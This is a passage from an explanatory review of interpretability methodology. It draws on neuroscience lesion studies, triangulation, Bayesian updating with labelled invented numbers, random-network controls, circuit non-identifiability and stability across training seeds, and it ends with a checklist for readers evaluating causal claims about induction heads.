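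Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried standard methods from neuroscience on the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers understand completely. It was used in early home computers, and a virtually identical chip ran the Atari games console. The 6502 has 3,510 transistors of the kind they studied. They simulated the chip with all its connections and recorded the state of every transistor while it started up Donkey Kong, Space Invaders or Pitfall.

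To imitate a lesion, they forced one transistor permanently on and checked whether the chip still got far enough to draw the game's first frame. They did this for every transistor. In 1,565 cases it made no difference, and in 1,560 it stopped all three games. Another 200 transistors stopped two games, and 186 stopped only one. (The published counts add up to one more than the number of transistors.)

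If disrupting a transistor stops only Donkey Kong, the transistor isn't necessarily specialised for that game. The games are programs stored in memory, and the chip carries out their instructions one at a time with general-purpose parts, such as circuits that add two numbers. Suppose that forcing a transistor on makes only sums above 127 come out wrong. If Donkey Kong's start-up code needs such a sum and the other two games' code doesn't, only Donkey Kong fails. A fourth game might fail as well, so the transistor's apparent speciality depends on which games the researchers chose.

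The same chip could produce a perfect double dissociation. Disabling one transistor would stop Donkey Kong but not Space Invaders, and disabling another would do the reverse, even though neither transistor has a function specific to either game. Yin and Steinhardt averaged over 19 tasks, so this objection applies less to their results, but all of those tasks had the same few-shot format.

Recording from the chip was no more reliable. Jonas and Kording found transistors whose activity depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel displayed, but they knew that none of the five examples they show is directly related to pixel brightness. They also summarised the activity of all the transistors in six patterns over time, some of which closely matched the chip's clock and the signal that switches between reading and writing memory. Those signals are real, but finding them did not reveal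 how the chip processes information.

One reply is that engineers design a processor, whereas a neural network is trained. The 6502 was designed with little redundancy, so almost half of its transistors are indispensable to all three games, but removing a single attention head from a trained network often has little effect. Training also puts knowledge of particular tasks into a network's weights, so it is more reasonable to look for a part of a network specialised for French than for a part of a general-purpose chip specialised for Donkey Kong. Jonas and Kording agree that we should be sceptical about generalising from processors to brains, though they see little reason to expect the methods to work better on brains.

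The chip is a closer comparison for in-context learning than this reply suggests. The prompt specifies the task, somewhat as a program does, and the network carries it out with machinery it also uses for other prompts. A head that matters for only one few-shot task may be performing a general step that the other tasks in the experiment didn't require.

The other reply is that better hypotheses would have helped. Brown (2014), in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer*, had already defended mechanistic theory with an older joke about fixing a radio. In the joke, an engineer traces the parts and draws the circuit, while a biologist buys a hundred radios, removes a transistor from each and listens for odd noises. Jonas and Kording likewise say they could have looked for adders if they had known the chip contains them. Their lesions would also have been more informative if they could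 have made the chip repeat a single operation.

Research on induction heads has both of these advantages. Elhage and colleagues had worked out a specific circuit from the weights of a two-layer attention-only model, and repeated random tokens are close to a program that runs only one operation. Ablations in that model identified the same heads as the analysis of the weights. This small test on a learned system with a known answer shows that ablation can work when researchers know what they are looking for, but it doesn't show that ablation alone would have led them to the circuit.

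### Neuroscience's doubts about mechanism

Some neuroscientists now question whether a mechanism is always the right thing to look for, including Ölveczky in *When traditional mechanistic approaches no longer work* (The Transmitter, 2026). Early in his career, he could follow signals through the retina, or from one song area of a finch's brain to the next, and see a complex computation break down into simple steps. The cortex has been much harder. He writes that many complex behaviours still can't be explained this way, and that explaining them will take new approaches and perhaps a new idea of what "understanding" means.

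Others object to the kind of causal claim that perturbation experiments support. The Transmitter's *Beyond Newtonian causation in neuroscience* gives the example of researchers who make a rodent freeze by stimulating cells in its amygdala with light. The essay supports Kevin Mitchell and Henry Potter's proposal to add other kinds of causal explanation to mechanistic ones. Showing that the cells can produce freezing leaves open when and why they normally do. Successfully steering a language model leaves the same question open about the behavior it produces.

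Interpretability researchers have followed a similar path, from small transformers they could understand to large ones they mostly can't. Google DeepMind's interpretability team turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering in 2025, and Anthropic's team moved away from its aim of full understanding in December 2026. The parallel suggests that neuroscience's difficulties aren't due only to missing data, since researchers with complete access to a network's weights and activity have had similar difficulties. It doesn't show that mechanistic explanation must fail in large networks.

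Narrower explanations can still be possible when complete ones are doubtful. Otchy and colleagues didn't need a full account of the finch's brain to show that Nif isn't essential for singing. Researchers can likewise find out whether a model needs its induction heads for translation without explaining the whole model.

### Evidence, designs and warnings

The comparison supplies almost no evidence about how a particular network works. Rats need their motor cortex to learn a skill but not to perform it, which doesn't make the same pattern any more likely for induction heads. To test for it, researchers have to suppress the heads during training and remove them afterwards, and the findings in rats add no further evidence once they have done both.

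The comparison can count as evidence about general explanations. Deep networks have no biochemistry but still show critical periods, which refutes the idea that only biochemical regulation could produce one. This doesn't show that regulation plays no part in kittens' critical periods. Achille and colleagues say that they don't mean to present deep networks as valid models of the brain.

Experimental designs transfer better if researchers design new controls. Hubel and Wiesel needed the open eye for comparison, but network researchers can use an undisturbed training run from the same starting weights.

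Of the lessons from neuroscience, warnings transfer best to neural networks because they don't require the two systems to be alike. The 6502 microprocessor has very little in common with a transformer or a brain, but it still shows that a part can be needed for only one task without being specialised for that task. The finches show that suddenly silencing a brain area can disrupt a behaviour that doesn't depend on information from that area.

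## Combining the lines of evidence

Each kind of indirect evidence is incomplete. Several results together make a strong case for a hypothesis only if their errors are independent and they distinguish it from both chance and the best rival hypothesis.

### Why repeating an experiment isn't enough

By some estimates, researchers can reliably replicate only about 40% of published findings. In *Robust research needs many lines of evidence*, Munafò and Davey Smith (2018) welcome efforts to replicate more of them but point out that a replication repeats any bias in the original method. In one common test, for example, cells make a fluorescent protein that shows how active they are. Some compounds that researchers use to alter the cells' activity have turned out to fluoresce too, which produces the same misleading result each time the test is repeated.

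Munafò and Davey Smith recommend triangulation, which means studying one question using several methods with unrelated assumptions, strengths and weaknesses. Lawlor, Tilling and Davey Smith (2016), in *Triangulation in aetiological epidemiology*, add that agreement is especially convincing when the methods' biases would push results in opposite directions.

Two experiments on induction heads used methods with opposite biases. Yin and Steinhardt ablated the heads in models with more than a billion weights. Ablation can make a component look less important than it is, because other components compensate. HAPAX suppressed copying during training, which can make a component look more important than it is, because the change may also impair other learning. Few-shot accuracy largely survived in both experiments, and neither bias easily explains both results.

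Methods can confirm each other's results only if they address the same question. An experiment that measures token-loss difference can't confirm one that measures few-shot accuracy, because the two measures capture different abilities.

### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much each result should change our minds. Belief in a hypothesis after a result is proportional to belief in it beforehand, multiplied by the probability of that result if the hypothesis is true:

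$$P(H \mid E) = \frac{P(H)\,P(E \mid H)}{\sum_{H'} P(H')\,P(E \mid H')}$$

The numbers in this example are invented. A researcher starts with three hypotheses about why induction heads and in-context learning are linked, then sees three results in turn.

| | Induction heads cause all in-context learning | A shared change causes both | The link is chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Belief at the start** | 30% | 30% | 40% |
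| Probability that they appear together | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| **Belief afterwards** | 49.6% | 49.6% | 0.7% |
| Probability that a new architecture shifts both | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.01 |
| **Belief afterwards** | 52.9% | 47.1% | under 0.1% |
| Probability that few-shot ability survives suppressed copying | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| **Belief afterwards** | 13.8% | 86.1% | under 0.1% |

For the first update, the products are 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27 for the causal hypothesis, 0.27 for the shared change and 0.4 × 0.01 = 0.004 for chance. Dividing each by their total, 0.544, gives the new beliefs. Seeing the heads and the ability appear together nearly rules out chance, but the causal hypothesis and the shared change remain equally likely because both predict that result equally well.

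The shift with a new architecture adds little support for the causal hypothesis, even though it comes from an intervention, because a shared change would probably shift too. The result has a probability of 0.9 under the causal hypothesis and 0.8 under a shared change, so it is only 1.125 times as likely under the causal hypothesis. Ten independent results of that strength would move even odds to only about 3.2 to 1, while four that were each three times as likely under the causal hypothesis would move them to 81 to 1. Modest results can therefore add up to a strong case, but only if they favour the hypothesis over its best rival.

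The figure of 0.8 is open to dispute. The researcher might think that the shared change, if there is one, is the network learning to combine layers. One-layer models with smeared keys developed in-context learning without combining any layers, so the researcher might assign 0.1 to that version of the shared change instead of 0.8. Belief in the causal hypothesis would then reach 90% after the architecture result and fall to 56%, instead of 14%, after the copying result. Writing the numbers down shows that the disagreement is about how well the rival predicts one experiment, though it doesn't settle who is right.

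The final probabilities also depend on which hypotheses we list, because Bayes' rule assigns probability only to those. Evidence that induction heads don't cause all in-context learning isn't evidence that they cause none of it, so we can add a fourth hypothesis, that they cause only the part that relies on copying. Suppose its prior probability is 10%, taken from chance, and it predicts the three results with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.7. Its posterior probability is then about 24%, compared with about 10% for the claim that the heads cause all in-context learning.

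*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes two experiments on mice that together separated rival explanations well. While a mouse waits to make a movement, neurons in the motor cortex on both sides of its brain show activity that predicts the movement. Each side might sustain this activity alone, the two sides might hold spare copies of it, or each might depend on the other. When researchers briefly silenced one side, the activity pattern quickly recovered. When they silenced both, it did not recover before the waiting period ended. The recovery counts against each side working alone, and the failure to recover suggests that the intact side had restored the silenced one. Hu and colleagues conclude that the two sides are partly redundant and linked, which neither experiment could have shown alone.

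### How experiments fail together

Multiplying probabilities in this way assumes that the results are independent once we know which hypothesis is true. A faulty measure violates this assumption.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an induction score has a 20% chance of being faulty in a way that makes every experiment seem to support the hypothesis. If the score is sound, an experiment supports a false hypothesis 10% of the time and a true one every time. A single experiment therefore supports a false hypothesis with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.28.

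| Supporting results | Probability if the hypothesis is false | How many times likelier if it is true |
|---|---|---|
| One experiment | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Three experiments, each with its own score | 0.022 | 46 |
| Three experiments with the same score | 0.201 | 5.0 |

With the same score, the second and third experiments add very little, and no number of further experiments could raise the last figure above 5.

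Different lines of evidence about induction heads can share an error because many studies identify the heads by where they attend on repeated random tokens. When Şahin and colleagues penalised that attention pattern, the heads learned to copy from one position away. In a network like that, a checkpoint study would show in-context learning improving without any apparent induction heads. An ablation would remove the wrong heads and do little harm, and a training-time intervention would seem to have prevented copying when it had not. All three would wrongly suggest that in-context learning doesn't need copying heads. A direct test of copying, like the one in the HAPAX paper, would expose the error.

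Experiments can also share a model. Many studies of induction heads use the Pythia family, so a peculiarity of its data or architecture could affect them all.

### Explanations of networks that have learned nothing

Méloux and colleagues, who compared interpretability to the brain scan of a dead salmon, warn that several methods, including some for finding circuits, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks. Correcting for multiple tests fixes the problem with the salmon scan but not all of the problems with these methods. The team showed why with probes, small classifiers trained to read a property from a network's activations. Their probes used BERT's activations to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. Probes on every layer of the trained network did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the same layer in 100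 copies of BERT with random weights.

They calculated significance by counting how many of the $B$ random copies scored at least as well as the trained network:

$$\hat{p} = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as well}}{B + 1}$$

If none of 20 random copies matches the trained network, $\hat{p}$ is 1/21, or just under 0.05, so this control doesn't have to take much compute.

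When the probes identified parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers also contain that information, but much of it is already in the vectors for individual words and survives a pass through random layers. Similarly, a probe could explain about 45% of the variation in places' latitude and longitude from Pythia-160M's token vectors alone, before any layer had processed them. After a pass through random layers, it could still explain about 38%. The trained layers did somewhat better than the random ones, and the difference was clearly significant by the end of the network. The comparison with random weights therefore measures what training added to the layers, while the comparison with guessing also counts what was already in the input.

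A random network provides a stricter version of the chance hypothesis, but it can't test for a shared change because it has neither induction heads nor the shared change. Méloux and colleagues consider correcting these artefacts a low bar and suggest further comparisons, such as with partly trained checkpoints or networks in which only one block has random weights.

### When several explanations fit equally well

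*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes to treat an explanation as a statistical estimate, with a stated uncertainty and explicit rivals. Researchers would first choose a set of questions about the network, such as what it outputs when they set a certain head to zero. They would then score each explanation $e$ by its average error:

$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\big[D(\text{network's answer to } q,\; e\text{'s answer to } q)\big]$$

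Here $q$ is a question drawn from the set and $D$ measures how far apart the two answers are. If only one explanation has the lowest possible error, the explanation is identifiable. If several share it, better statistics won't distinguish between them, and the paper recommends reporting them all.

The paper's smallest example is a network that copies its input, 0 or 1, to two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. If researchers test only normal outputs, three circuits have no error: A alone, B alone, and both. Preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help, since A and B are interchangeable. But if the researchers also set the input to 0 and force A to 1, the network outputs 1, while the circuit with only B predicts 0. Forcing B to 1 instead rules out the circuit with only A, leaving only the circuit with both units.

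In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and three colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They tried every possible circuit in the network and found 85 that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. The neurons in each of these circuits could be consistently interpreted as logic gates in about 536 different ways on average.

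They also worked in the other direction, starting with two different algorithms for XOR and searching for neurons that matched each algorithm's steps. A match was perfect if changing a step in the algorithm always had the same effect as changing the corresponding neurons. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm, so even these interventions did not show which algorithm the network used.

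The problem got worse in larger networks. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on more logic gates at once reduced the number, up to about four gates. This gives some reason to hope that a language model, which has to do many things with the same weights, has fewer alternative interpretations. But these networks were tiny, and nobody can list every circuit in a large one.

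*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* found a milder form of the problem in language models. The team studied five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights and extracted 75 circuits for copying a repeated sequence, varying how common the copied tokens were in the training data. The circuits for rare and common tokens contained different connections, which would normally suggest different mechanisms. Yet connections found with one group of tokens also helped with the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

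To check that their tests could detect a real difference, the team trained small transformers to follow two rules that relied on different components, and the tests distinguished the two. The differences among the Pythia circuits therefore probably come from the search, which has to select from interchangeable connections.

The evaluation method can hide this. Some studies keep every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit, even those the search excluded. In the Pythia experiments, doing so raised the circuits' apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

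The choice of examples can also affect which circuit a search finds. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated the search for circuits on 100 resampled versions of the same dataset, and also with paraphrased prompts and different settings. In GPT-2 small and two versions of a Llama model with a billion weights, small changes could produce very different circuits. They recommend routinely resampling the data and reporting how much the resulting circuits overlap.

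If several circuits reproduce a network's output, any of them can be used to predict its behaviour on ordinary inputs. But the choice between them can matter when the goal is to change the network. In the example with units A and B, someone who accepted the circuit with only A would wrongly expect removing A to disable the network.

### What stays the same across checkpoints, sizes and seeds

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) followed circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. They found that individual heads changed function during training. In the 160-million-weight model, one head began to act as a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped at about 30 billion. Another head continued sequences, for instance by raising the score of "Friday"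 after "Thursday", but lost this role late in training, just as a third head took it over. The model's performance stayed steady throughout.

To find out whether the algorithm had changed too, the team mapped the steps of the name task at the end of training and measured how much each step mattered at earlier checkpoints. Each step's importance stayed stable once the circuit had formed. The heads that supply the final answer accounted for more than 70% of the effect of all the components that could have supplied it. Larger models used much the same steps but also relied on a type of head that the 160-million-weight model did not use.

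This is good evidence that the known steps persisted, but the test was not designed to detect a new mechanism forming alongside them. Tigges and colleagues also caution that they studied one model family and simple tasks, and that harder tasks may allow a wider range of algorithms.

Biderman and colleagues conclude that a claim about a particular neuron may hold only by chance in a single model, so a theory should describe mechanisms at a level that stays constant. They also cite work in which even the high-level mechanism differed between training runs, and the models behaved differently on unusual inputs. The stable algorithm in the name task may therefore not be typical.

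Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared seeds directly in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*. They trained 26 small architectures from scratch, most of them 50 times each, and matched each head with the head in the same layer of another run that attended most similarly on the same prompts. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity was about 1.0 in the first layer but only 0.70 in the fifth. Middle layers were generally the least stable, and they were less stable in deeper models. Weight decay, which discourages large weights during training, made the heads considerably more stable. The residual stream varied much less than the heads did, as we would expect if different heads can do the same work. However, the comparison covers only where heads attend, so two matched heads might still write different things to the stream.

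In *Start Making Sense(s)*, Rivière and Trott (2025) searched nine seeds of a 14-million-parameter Pythia model for attention heads that help distinguish the senses of an ambiguous word. According to Biderman and colleagues, the layers containing the most important heads varied from seed to seed.

A result that holds across seeds is unlikely to be an accident of one training run. But agreement across seeds does little to rule out a confound in the data or the architecture, because the confound will recur in every run, like the fluorescent compound in the cell experiments.

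### Checks for a reader

Readers often have to work out a study's assumptions for themselves. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) examined ten hand-picked papers and found that none had a section on the assumptions behind its causal claims, though six discussed them in part. Five treated a performance measure, such as how well a circuit reproduces the model's output, as enough to support a causal claim. A second audit, of 30 papers, also found no such sections, but its coders worked from titles and abstracts, so it is weak evidence about the papers' main texts.

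Lin and Liu want authors to list their assumptions, test at least one and explain how the conclusions would change if an assumption failed. A reader can ask for much the same:

1. What exactly is the claim? "Induction heads drive in-context learning" could mean that a network needs them to learn the ability or to use it, and the ability could be either of two quite different things.
2. What is the best rival explanation, and which of the results would be surprising if it were true?
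3. Do the experiments share a score, a dataset or a model family that could mislead them all? If they share a score, did anyone check it against the network's behaviour?
4. How did the method do on a control, such as an untrained network or randomly chosen heads? Did the researchers select units on one set of data and test them on another?
5. Did anyone look for a different circuit that works equally well?
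6. Does the result hold for other seeds, checkpoints and model sizes? If so, do the same heads recur or only the same algorithm?
7. Which assumption is the conclusion most sensitive to, and what would be left of the conclusion without it?
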